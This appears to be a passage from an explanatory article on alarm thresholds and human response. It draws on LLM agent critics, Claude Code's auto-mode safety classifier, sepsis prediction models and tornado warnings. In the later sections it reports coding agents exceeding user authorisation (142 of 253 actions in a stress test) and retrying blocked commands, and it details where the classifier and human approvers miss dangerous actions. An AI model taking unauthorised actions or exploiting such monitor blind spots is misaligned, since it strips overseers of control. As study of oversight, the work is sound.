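| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on both. Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld was statistically significant but close to the smallest effect the test could detect, so Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence only of the effect's direction.

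At all six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9, the critic's interruptions lowered Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA, from 57 per cent without them to between 43 and 54 per cent. Interrupting just as often but at random steps gave 49 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the critic at its usual threshold. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the interruptions themselves rather than their timing.

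In every run that the critic spoiled, the agent had answered correctly within its first two steps when left alone. For example, Qwen immediately had the right answer when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. An alarm then made it search, the search triggered more alarms, and it ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent.

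### The disruption-recovery rule

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. The critic rescues a fraction p × r of all runs and spoils a fraction (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

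This is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d/(r + d).

In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly and failed on 42. With the critic, 7 of the failures became successes and 11 of the successes became failures, so the score fell by four points. That makes r = 7/42, or 0.17, and d = 11/58, or 0.19. At these rates, the critic would help only if Qwen failed on more than 53 per cent of questions, and it failed on 42 per cent.

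ALFWorld was different because failure was so common. In a pilot test with 50 tasks, Qwen failed on 89 per cent. The critic rescued a bad run with probability r of about 0.12 and spoiled a good one with probability d of about 0.56, but bad runs outnumbered good ones by about eight to one. The rule predicts a gain when the failure rate is above 82 per cent, and here it was correct.

The rule is arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs that supplied the three rates. How well it forecasts new runs depends on how accurately a pilot measures those rates. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, but with 50 tasks, an agent that succeeds on a tenth of them provides only about five successes per pass from which to estimate d.

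Chance also inflates r and d. Choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 57 to 68 per cent, so about 11 questions in 100 failed on one attempt and succeeded on the other without any critic. Some of the 7 rescues and 11 spoiled runs probably had nothing to do with the alarms. The overall success rate is a safer measure because these chance changes cancel out in it on average.

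The study's pooled counts are hard to reconcile with its success rates. For GLM on HotPotQA and GAIA, the counts show 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones, which would mean a clear gain. Yet GLM never did better with the critic on either benchmark. The measured losses are stronger evidence than the values of r and d that the study uses to explain them.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated that scores on HotPotQA would have risen by 4.0 to 7.7 points if the critic had interrupted only runs that were going to fail. Even with an AUC of 1, these interruptions would have rescued only about 18 per cent of Qwen's failures. Choosing the better of two complete runs could raise scores further, but it suits only tasks where a failed run does no lasting harm.

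Both interventions were basic, and the researchers suggest that more targeted corrections might spoil fewer runs. When the agent's own model wrote a more detailed, specific warning to replace the standard one, Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent.

### When a catastrophe costs more than a failed task

The rule counts a rescued run and a spoiled run as equally important. If a catastrophe is k times as harmful as a spoiled run, and p and r now refer to catastrophes, intervention is worthwhile when p × r × k is greater than (1 − p) × d, which means when

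p > d/(k × r + d).

With the pilot's values of r and d, the break-even rate falls from 82 per cent to about 0.5 per cent if a catastrophe is 1,000 times as harmful as a spoiled good run (k = 1,000). If one run in 10,000 is a catastrophe, k has to exceed about 47,000 for intervention to reduce total harm. Even then, the system would spoil more than half of its good runs, so few users would keep it switched on.

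A higher threshold reduces that damage. Suppose that an alarm spoils a share s of the good runs it interrupts and prevents a share q of the catastrophes it interrupts, and that runs without an alarm carry on unchanged. Then d is the false positive rate times s, and r is the true positive rate times q. The condition becomes

odds that an alarm is real > s/(q × k).

For the earlier predictor with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the odds that a flagged action was catastrophic were about 0.009 when one action in 10,000 was catastrophic. If alarms spoil a fifth of the good actions they interrupt and prevent half of the catastrophes, intervention is worthwhile when a catastrophe is more than about 44 times as harmful as a spoiled action.

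The values of r and d from the critic experiment may not apply to catastrophes. In that experiment, an intervention counted as a rescue only if the agent then completed its task, but stopping an agent may be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If a person reviews a safe action and lets it continue, the delay may also be only a few minutes. However, stopping an agent halfway through a database change could cause harm that finishing the change would have avoided.

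### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how people respond when an agent asks for permission. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the auto mode classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89 per cent).

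The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised sensitivity by only 0.6 percentage points. A second check adds less than its sensitivity implies if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people to recognise.

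The testers also did worse later in sessions, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but it could also be that the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through quickly. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a randomly chosen point.

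In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything it shows them. By June 2026, however, about 48 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let practically any code run without a prompt.

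Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. An engineer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. The classifier was tested on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, so its performance on real traffic is a better guide to its sensitivity in ordinary use.

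The comparison gives two sensitivities without the corresponding false positive rates, so it does not place the testers and the classifier on one ROC plot. A classifier that blocked every command would have had a sensitivity of 100 per cent. For a rough check, suppose the testers rejected 3 per cent of safe commands, the rejection rate in ordinary use. If scores for safe and dangerous commands followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier no better than the testers at telling the two kinds of command apart would have to block about 67 per cent of safe commands to catch 89 per cent of dangerous ones. Developers would be unlikely to tolerate that, so the classifier is probably better at the task as well as more cautious. Measuring how much better would require false positive rates from the same test.

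### Why people miss rare targets

Laboratory research offers one explanation for the testers' poor results. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching a cluttered image for an object are much more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. The participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

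Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people who searched for a tool among other objects. Half of them could not change an answer after giving it.

| Images with a target | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, all three rows fit a single ROC curve, with the centres of the bell curves about 3.7 standard deviations apart. On that reading, rarity raised people's threshold but did not make them worse at telling the images apart.

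The other half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before their corrections, they missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent of targets, much like the first group. After them, they missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and rarity had no statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often noticed the rare target but had already pressed the wrong key. A short delay between approving a command and running it might likewise let a reviewer catch some mistakes, although this experiment did not involve commands.

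Later work supports the effect, but its cause is disputed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls and asked them at intervals whether their minds had wandered. People again missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

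Much rarer targets may be even harder to find. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

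Results from professionals are mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy, and note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while participants in their own experiment spent less than three seconds. But according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. A person approving an agent's commands probably works at a pace closer to that of Fleck and Mitroff's participants.

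The effect is also difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe's group, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms. An operator could similarly plant dangerous commands among a reviewer's alarms and reveal them afterwards, but the reviewer would spend more time on alarms and might stop more safe commands.

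### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

People may also stop responding because earlier alarms were false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) examined it in experiments that varied factors such as the timing of warnings and the probability of the threat. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored people's confidence in the next warning.

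In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested how 138 students responded to alarms while doing another demanding task. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. Most students responded to about the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. This is a poor strategy if a missed catastrophe is far worse than a wasted response, because every alarm is then worth answering.

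False alarms and misses can harm performance in different ways. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (attending to other things while it is silent). In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested this with 32 students.

The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm missed 80 per cent of the times the gauge left its range but gave no false alarms. A fourth group's alarm caught every such time but also sounded in 80 per cent of the trials where the gauge stayed in range.

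The last two alarms were each right in 60 per cent of trials. Both also have an AUC of 0.6 when straight lines join each one's single operating point to the corners of the ROC plot. The table shows how well the students did with these alarms. The students' sensitivity index, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves for failures and safe trials, so a higher value means better detection.

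| Alarm | d′ of the students | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms detected failures less well than those with no alarm. They still responded to 93 per cent of the true alarms, but slowly, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. While the alarm was silent, they also did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect alarm, although they could safely have ignored the gauge then because their own alarm never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

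This does not show that false alarms are worse than misses for a catastrophe predictor. When the miss-prone alarm stayed silent during a failure, the students caught the failure themselves about 95 per cent of the time, because they were watching the gauge. An operator who uses a predictor to avoid constant watching has no such backup. Each group also had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one from the miss-prone group.

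Studies of drivers have given less consistent results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false alarm moved over more slowly for an approaching emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true alarms, but a second false alarm made no further difference. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reviews earlier simulator studies, including some in which more false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In one study, drivers with an unreliable warning had an advantage when it missed a hazard, because they had learned to ignore it. The cry-wolf effect is therefore a real risk, but its size in a driving simulator or a town under a tornado warning is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

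### One threshold, two sensitivities

Designers of safety alarms usually set low thresholds to avoid misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and explains that the resulting false alarms can make operators respond more slowly or less often. Lowering the threshold therefore raises one factor in the prevention formula, the predictor's sensitivity, but can reduce another, the chance of a correct response.

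A simple model shows how large the loss could be. Suppose that 5 per cent of runs are catastrophes and that the predictor is the narrow one from the discussion of thresholds, which has an AUC of 0.92. Suppose also that reviewers match probabilities, answering a share of alarms equal to the precision and choosing them at random, and that every response to a real alarm works.

| Threshold | Catastrophes that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real, and share answered | Catastrophes prevented |
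|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 86% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 27% |
| 1 | 84% | 22% | 18% |
| 0 | 98% | 9% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 nearly doubles the predictor's sensitivity but reduces prevented catastrophes by two thirds. The ROC curve for the predictor and reviewer together can fall as the threshold drops, although the predictor's own curve never does.

The model's predictions are too pessimistic when people can easily check an alarm. In the gauge experiment, 56 per cent of the false-alarm-prone system's alarms were real, yet the students responded to 93 per cent of the real ones. Checking slowed their responses, which matters if only a few seconds remain to stop the agent.

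Rarity could have a similar effect even on reviewers who look at every alarm. For reviewers who see only flagged cases, the predictor's precision is the proportion of cases that are real catastrophes. If the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured applied, reviewers would recognise 93 per cent of flagged catastrophes when half of the alarms were real, but 70 per cent when 1 per cent were. A predictor that flagged 90 per cent of catastrophes with 1 per cent precision would then lead reviewers to recognise 63 per cent of all catastrophes. A stricter threshold that flagged only 70 per cent but made half of the alarms real would lead them to recognise 65 per cent, with far fewer alarms to review.

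A lower threshold generally prevents more catastrophes only if sensitivity rises proportionally more than the chance of an effective response falls. Moving the narrow predictor's threshold from 2 to 1 raises its sensitivity from 50 to 84 per cent, so the change prevents more catastrophes only if reviewers' response rate falls by less than about 40 per cent. The predictor's ROC curve does not measure how the response rate changes. A tester would have to run the predictor with real reviewers at several thresholds, long enough for habits to form, and count the catastrophes they stop and the safe runs they interrupt.

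## Alarms in use in hospitals, weather services and coding agents

An alarm in daily use is used at the real base rate and by real users, conditions that recorded runs and paid experiments can only approximate. But when people respond to the alarm, they also change the outcomes that would show whether it was right.

Suppose a hospital alarm goes off for 100 patients, 20 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who deteriorate. Its precision is 20 per cent and its sensitivity is 20/30, or 67 per cent. If nurses respond and prevent half of the 20 deteriorations, the hospital records 10 true positives, 90 apparent false alarms and 10 misses. Because the prevented deteriorations are counted as false alarms, recorded precision falls to 10 per cent and recorded sensitivity to 50 per cent.

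Records can also make an alarm look more accurate than it is. Suppose instead that the nurses prevent nothing, but doctors treat ten of the falsely flagged patients for the illness, and the hospital identifies cases by that treatment. Those ten patients count as true positives, which raises recorded precision to 30 per cent and recorded sensitivity to 75 per cent. The records also omit some misses, because nobody notices the harm or connects it to the missing alarm.

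### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a predictor that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The table counts a stay as flagged if the score reached 6.

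| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and flagged 17 per cent of the other stays. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Many of the correct alerts also added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

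Doctors who reassessed patients whenever the score exceeded 6 would have had a heavier workload, evaluating 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the conclusions, saying that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have increased the share of cases that the model missed, which was already 67 per cent. Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4 per cent reduction in deaths from sepsis. That study compared the periods before and after staff began to receive alerts, so other changes in care could have contributed.

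The Prisma study also reported a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a precision of 34 per cent. It used a threshold of 5 instead of 6 and identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's own analysis defined sepsis and its timing differently, but was not wrong. He considers billing codes too imprecise to show when a patient became ill.

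### Scores before and after doctors act

The timing of the scores matters even more than the threshold. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays, about 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They calculated the AUC of Epic's original model three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

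| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.47 |

The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis and started treatment. Such a score helps separate patients with sepsis from those without, but it comes too late to alert the doctor. Smith says in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the prediction is then unlikely to make a difference.

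An AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, can occur even if patients who later developed sepsis looked no healthier than others. If each stay is represented by its highest score, ending septic patients' records when clinicians recognize sepsis gives those patients fewer chances to reach a high score.

Emergency departments had similar trouble with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers about 146,000 visits to two county departments. The model flagged 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis, which would be a precision of 31 per cent if timing were ignored. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis occurred within six hours, precision was 7.6 per cent and sensitivity 14.7 per cent. The median lead time was zero minutes.

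Alerts may help patients even when the ROC curve is poor. Tarabichi, Cheng and Bar-Shain (2022) ran a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in one emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The system scored every patient, and the trial randomised whether staff and pharmacists saw the warning for a flagged patient. Among about 600 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and the group with warnings spent more days alive and out of hospital. Responses to alerts distort the outcomes in an ordinary validation, whereas a randomised trial measures the effect of those responses. The trial was small and took place at one site, where pharmacists also received the warnings, so another hospital could not expect the same benefit from the score alone.

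### A better model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and tuned it to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set a separate threshold for each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

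| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The original version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. The new version kept most of its advantage, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

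MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The threshold needed for 60 per cent sensitivity varied from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected.

The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If none of them received a useful alert, the model caught only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there.

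Precision was much lower when each score counted separately. With a four-hour prediction window, only 2 to 4 per cent of scores above the threshold were correct, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

The model was already in use during the study, so its alerts may have influenced the labels. A patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch. All four systems had already used alerts from the original model, so the new version probably changed doctors'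 behaviour less than a first alarm would have. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but patients with sepsis still could not count as misses if nobody ordered a culture and antibiotics for them.

### Scores that nobody saw

Hospitals can test a predictor without influencing the outcomes by running it in silent mode, where it calculates scores but shows them to nobody. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an untuned copy of the second version that ran silently at three hospitals near Boston. The preprint covers 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

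With each stay counted once, the AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62 per cent and gave six false alerts for every true one. With each prediction counted separately, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The researchers calculated the second AUC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so it compares patients at the same point in their stay.

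Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method exaggerates performance. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had fewer opportunities for a false alarm than patients who stayed longer.

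Muting the alerts for eight hours after each one, which was meant to spare doctors' attention, lowered the same model's hourly AUC to 0.53. Early false alerts had suppressed later alerts nearer the onset of sepsis.

Even an alert that comes before the official onset of sepsis may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, a standard definition of sepsis. Validations of the second version of Epic's model used the same definition, and the median alert came 1.9 hours before onset at Emory and 4.2 hours before onset at MetroHealth. Eight cases are too few to establish the right deadline, but they show why testers should measure lead time from the moment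 when treatment should begin.

### Tornado warnings and the false alarm ratio

Weather services have an advantage in assessing their alarms because a warning cannot prevent a tornado. Even if people take shelter and fewer are injured, forecasters can still check whether a tornado occurred. However, records can miss tornadoes that cross empty land, and a warning may make investigators more likely to look for damage.

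The US National Weather Service reports the probability of detection, which is sensitivity under another name, and the false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = FP/(TP + FP) = 1 − precision.

In recent years, its warnings have covered roughly 60 per cent of tornadoes, and about 70 per cent of the warnings have been false alarms. The second figure is a share of all warnings, so it differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of safe situations in which forecasters issue a warning.

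The false alarm ratio and the false positive rate differ greatly when the event is rare. Suppose a region has a million hours without a tornado and forecasters issue 100 hour-long warnings, 70 of them false. The false alarm ratio is 70 per cent, but the false positive rate is 0.007 per cent. Counting safe cases by day or by county would change the false positive rate, whereas the false alarm ratio is calculated without counting safe cases. In the first Michigan study of sepsis alerts, the false alarm ratio was 88 per cent and the false positive rate was 17 per cent.

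The tornado warning record also shows an alarm moving along its ROC curve. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses signal detection theory to separate the quality of the warnings from the threshold for issuing them. In 2012, the service shortened the standard duration of its warnings and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the probability of detection and the lead time, so whether the warnings seemed to have improved depended on which measure was used.

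### False alarms and casualties

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after controlling for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries.

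Surveys of the public have given conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. Respondents' estimates of the ratio did not match their counties' actual figures, and those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter.

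None of these studies assigned false alarms at random. Counties with many false alarms may also have different storms, housing or access to shelter, and statistical adjustment can miss some of those differences. The surveys rely on self-reported behaviour. The casualty study measures harm but has no data on whether anyone ignored a warning. The casualty result is still enough reason to take the harm from false alarms seriously.

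### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

A false alarm does much less harm if the system can handle it without a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works this way. Claude Code allows read-only operations and edits to files within the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions.

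The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information and reasons step by step before it decides. The classifier blocks only actions that both stages flag.

| | False positive rate, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
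| Stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two keeps about 5 per cent (0.4/8.5) of stage one's false alarms and about 89 per cent (83/93.4) of its true ones. It cannot flag an action that stage one allowed, so adding it can only lower sensitivity. However, the two-stage design limits the compute-heavy reasoning to fewer than one in ten safe actions.

The cost formula for choosing a threshold also shows when the second stage is worth having. The second stage avoids 8.1 false alarms per 100 safe actions but adds 10.4 misses per 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, stage one alone is better only if a miss is more than about 7,800 times as harmful as a false alarm. An irreversible loss of customer data could conceivably be that much more harmful, particularly if a false alarm wastes only a few seconds.

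The miss rate behind this calculation is uncertain because the sample is small. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 actions, or about nine, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed a smaller share of the synthetic data leaks, which were far more numerous, but they represent only one kind of danger.

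In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Whether an action is dangerous therefore depends partly on what the user meant, which may not be clear from the text.

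### When a false alarm costs one retry

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns its reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code stops to ask a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a user, it ends the session instead.

The low false positive rate makes this rule practical. At 0.4 per cent, an agent would make 5,000 safe calls on average before false blocks alone reached the limit of 20, compared with about 235 if only stage one were used. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but an agent that retries a similar action may well be wrongly blocked again.

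Anthropic writes that the agent usually finds another path after a false block, but doesn't say how often. This is worth measuring because interruptions in the critic experiments described earlier made agents fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. Claude Code's classifier should do less damage, since it blocks far fewer safe actions than the critic did and explains each block.

Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret than the error rates. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10 per cent of its sessions. With a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 25 independent safe calls would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could produce a similar figure. Anthropic presents Gusto's figure as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but nobody can tell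 how many blocks were correct without knowing the length of the sessions or reviewing the blocked actions.

Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. These figures measure harm, which matters more to an operator than detection. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that shared their data. Auto mode could have a lower percentage without being safer if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

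### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An independent test produced a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine system maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many targets they covered and how much harm a mistake could do. Each simulated system also contained items similar to the targets that the user had not authorised the agent to change.

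The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 87 per cent. It also blocked 20 per cent of the authorised actions.

The tests counted different actions, which explains part of the gap between 81 and 17 per cent. The stress test included 93 edits to project files, which the classifier did not check, and 51 of these were unauthorised. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 per cent of the authorised ones.

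The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, whereas Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work at the company. Auto mode missed 11 per cent of the clearly dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 paid testers. A classifier can recognise an obviously destructive command and still fail to tell which of two similarly named jobs belongs to the user.

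The labels also differ between the stress test and Anthropic's sample. The stress test used a fixed policy that listed the permitted targets for each request, and a language model judged every action against it. A person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44. Under this policy, cancelling a colleague's job counts as a violation even if the colleague would never have noticed, whereas an action counted in Anthropic's sample only if somebody objected to it.

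In the stress test, auto mode blocked 19 per cent of unauthorised actions and 20 per cent of authorised ones. Its operating point is therefore almost exactly on the diagonal of the ROC plot, and a different threshold cannot explain the results. However, these rates are averages, and results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
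| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting code branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

Auto mode did much better than chance on the task of cancelling jobs. The task of deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would have been 64 per cent. Most of the false alarms came from the task of restarting services, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted separately.

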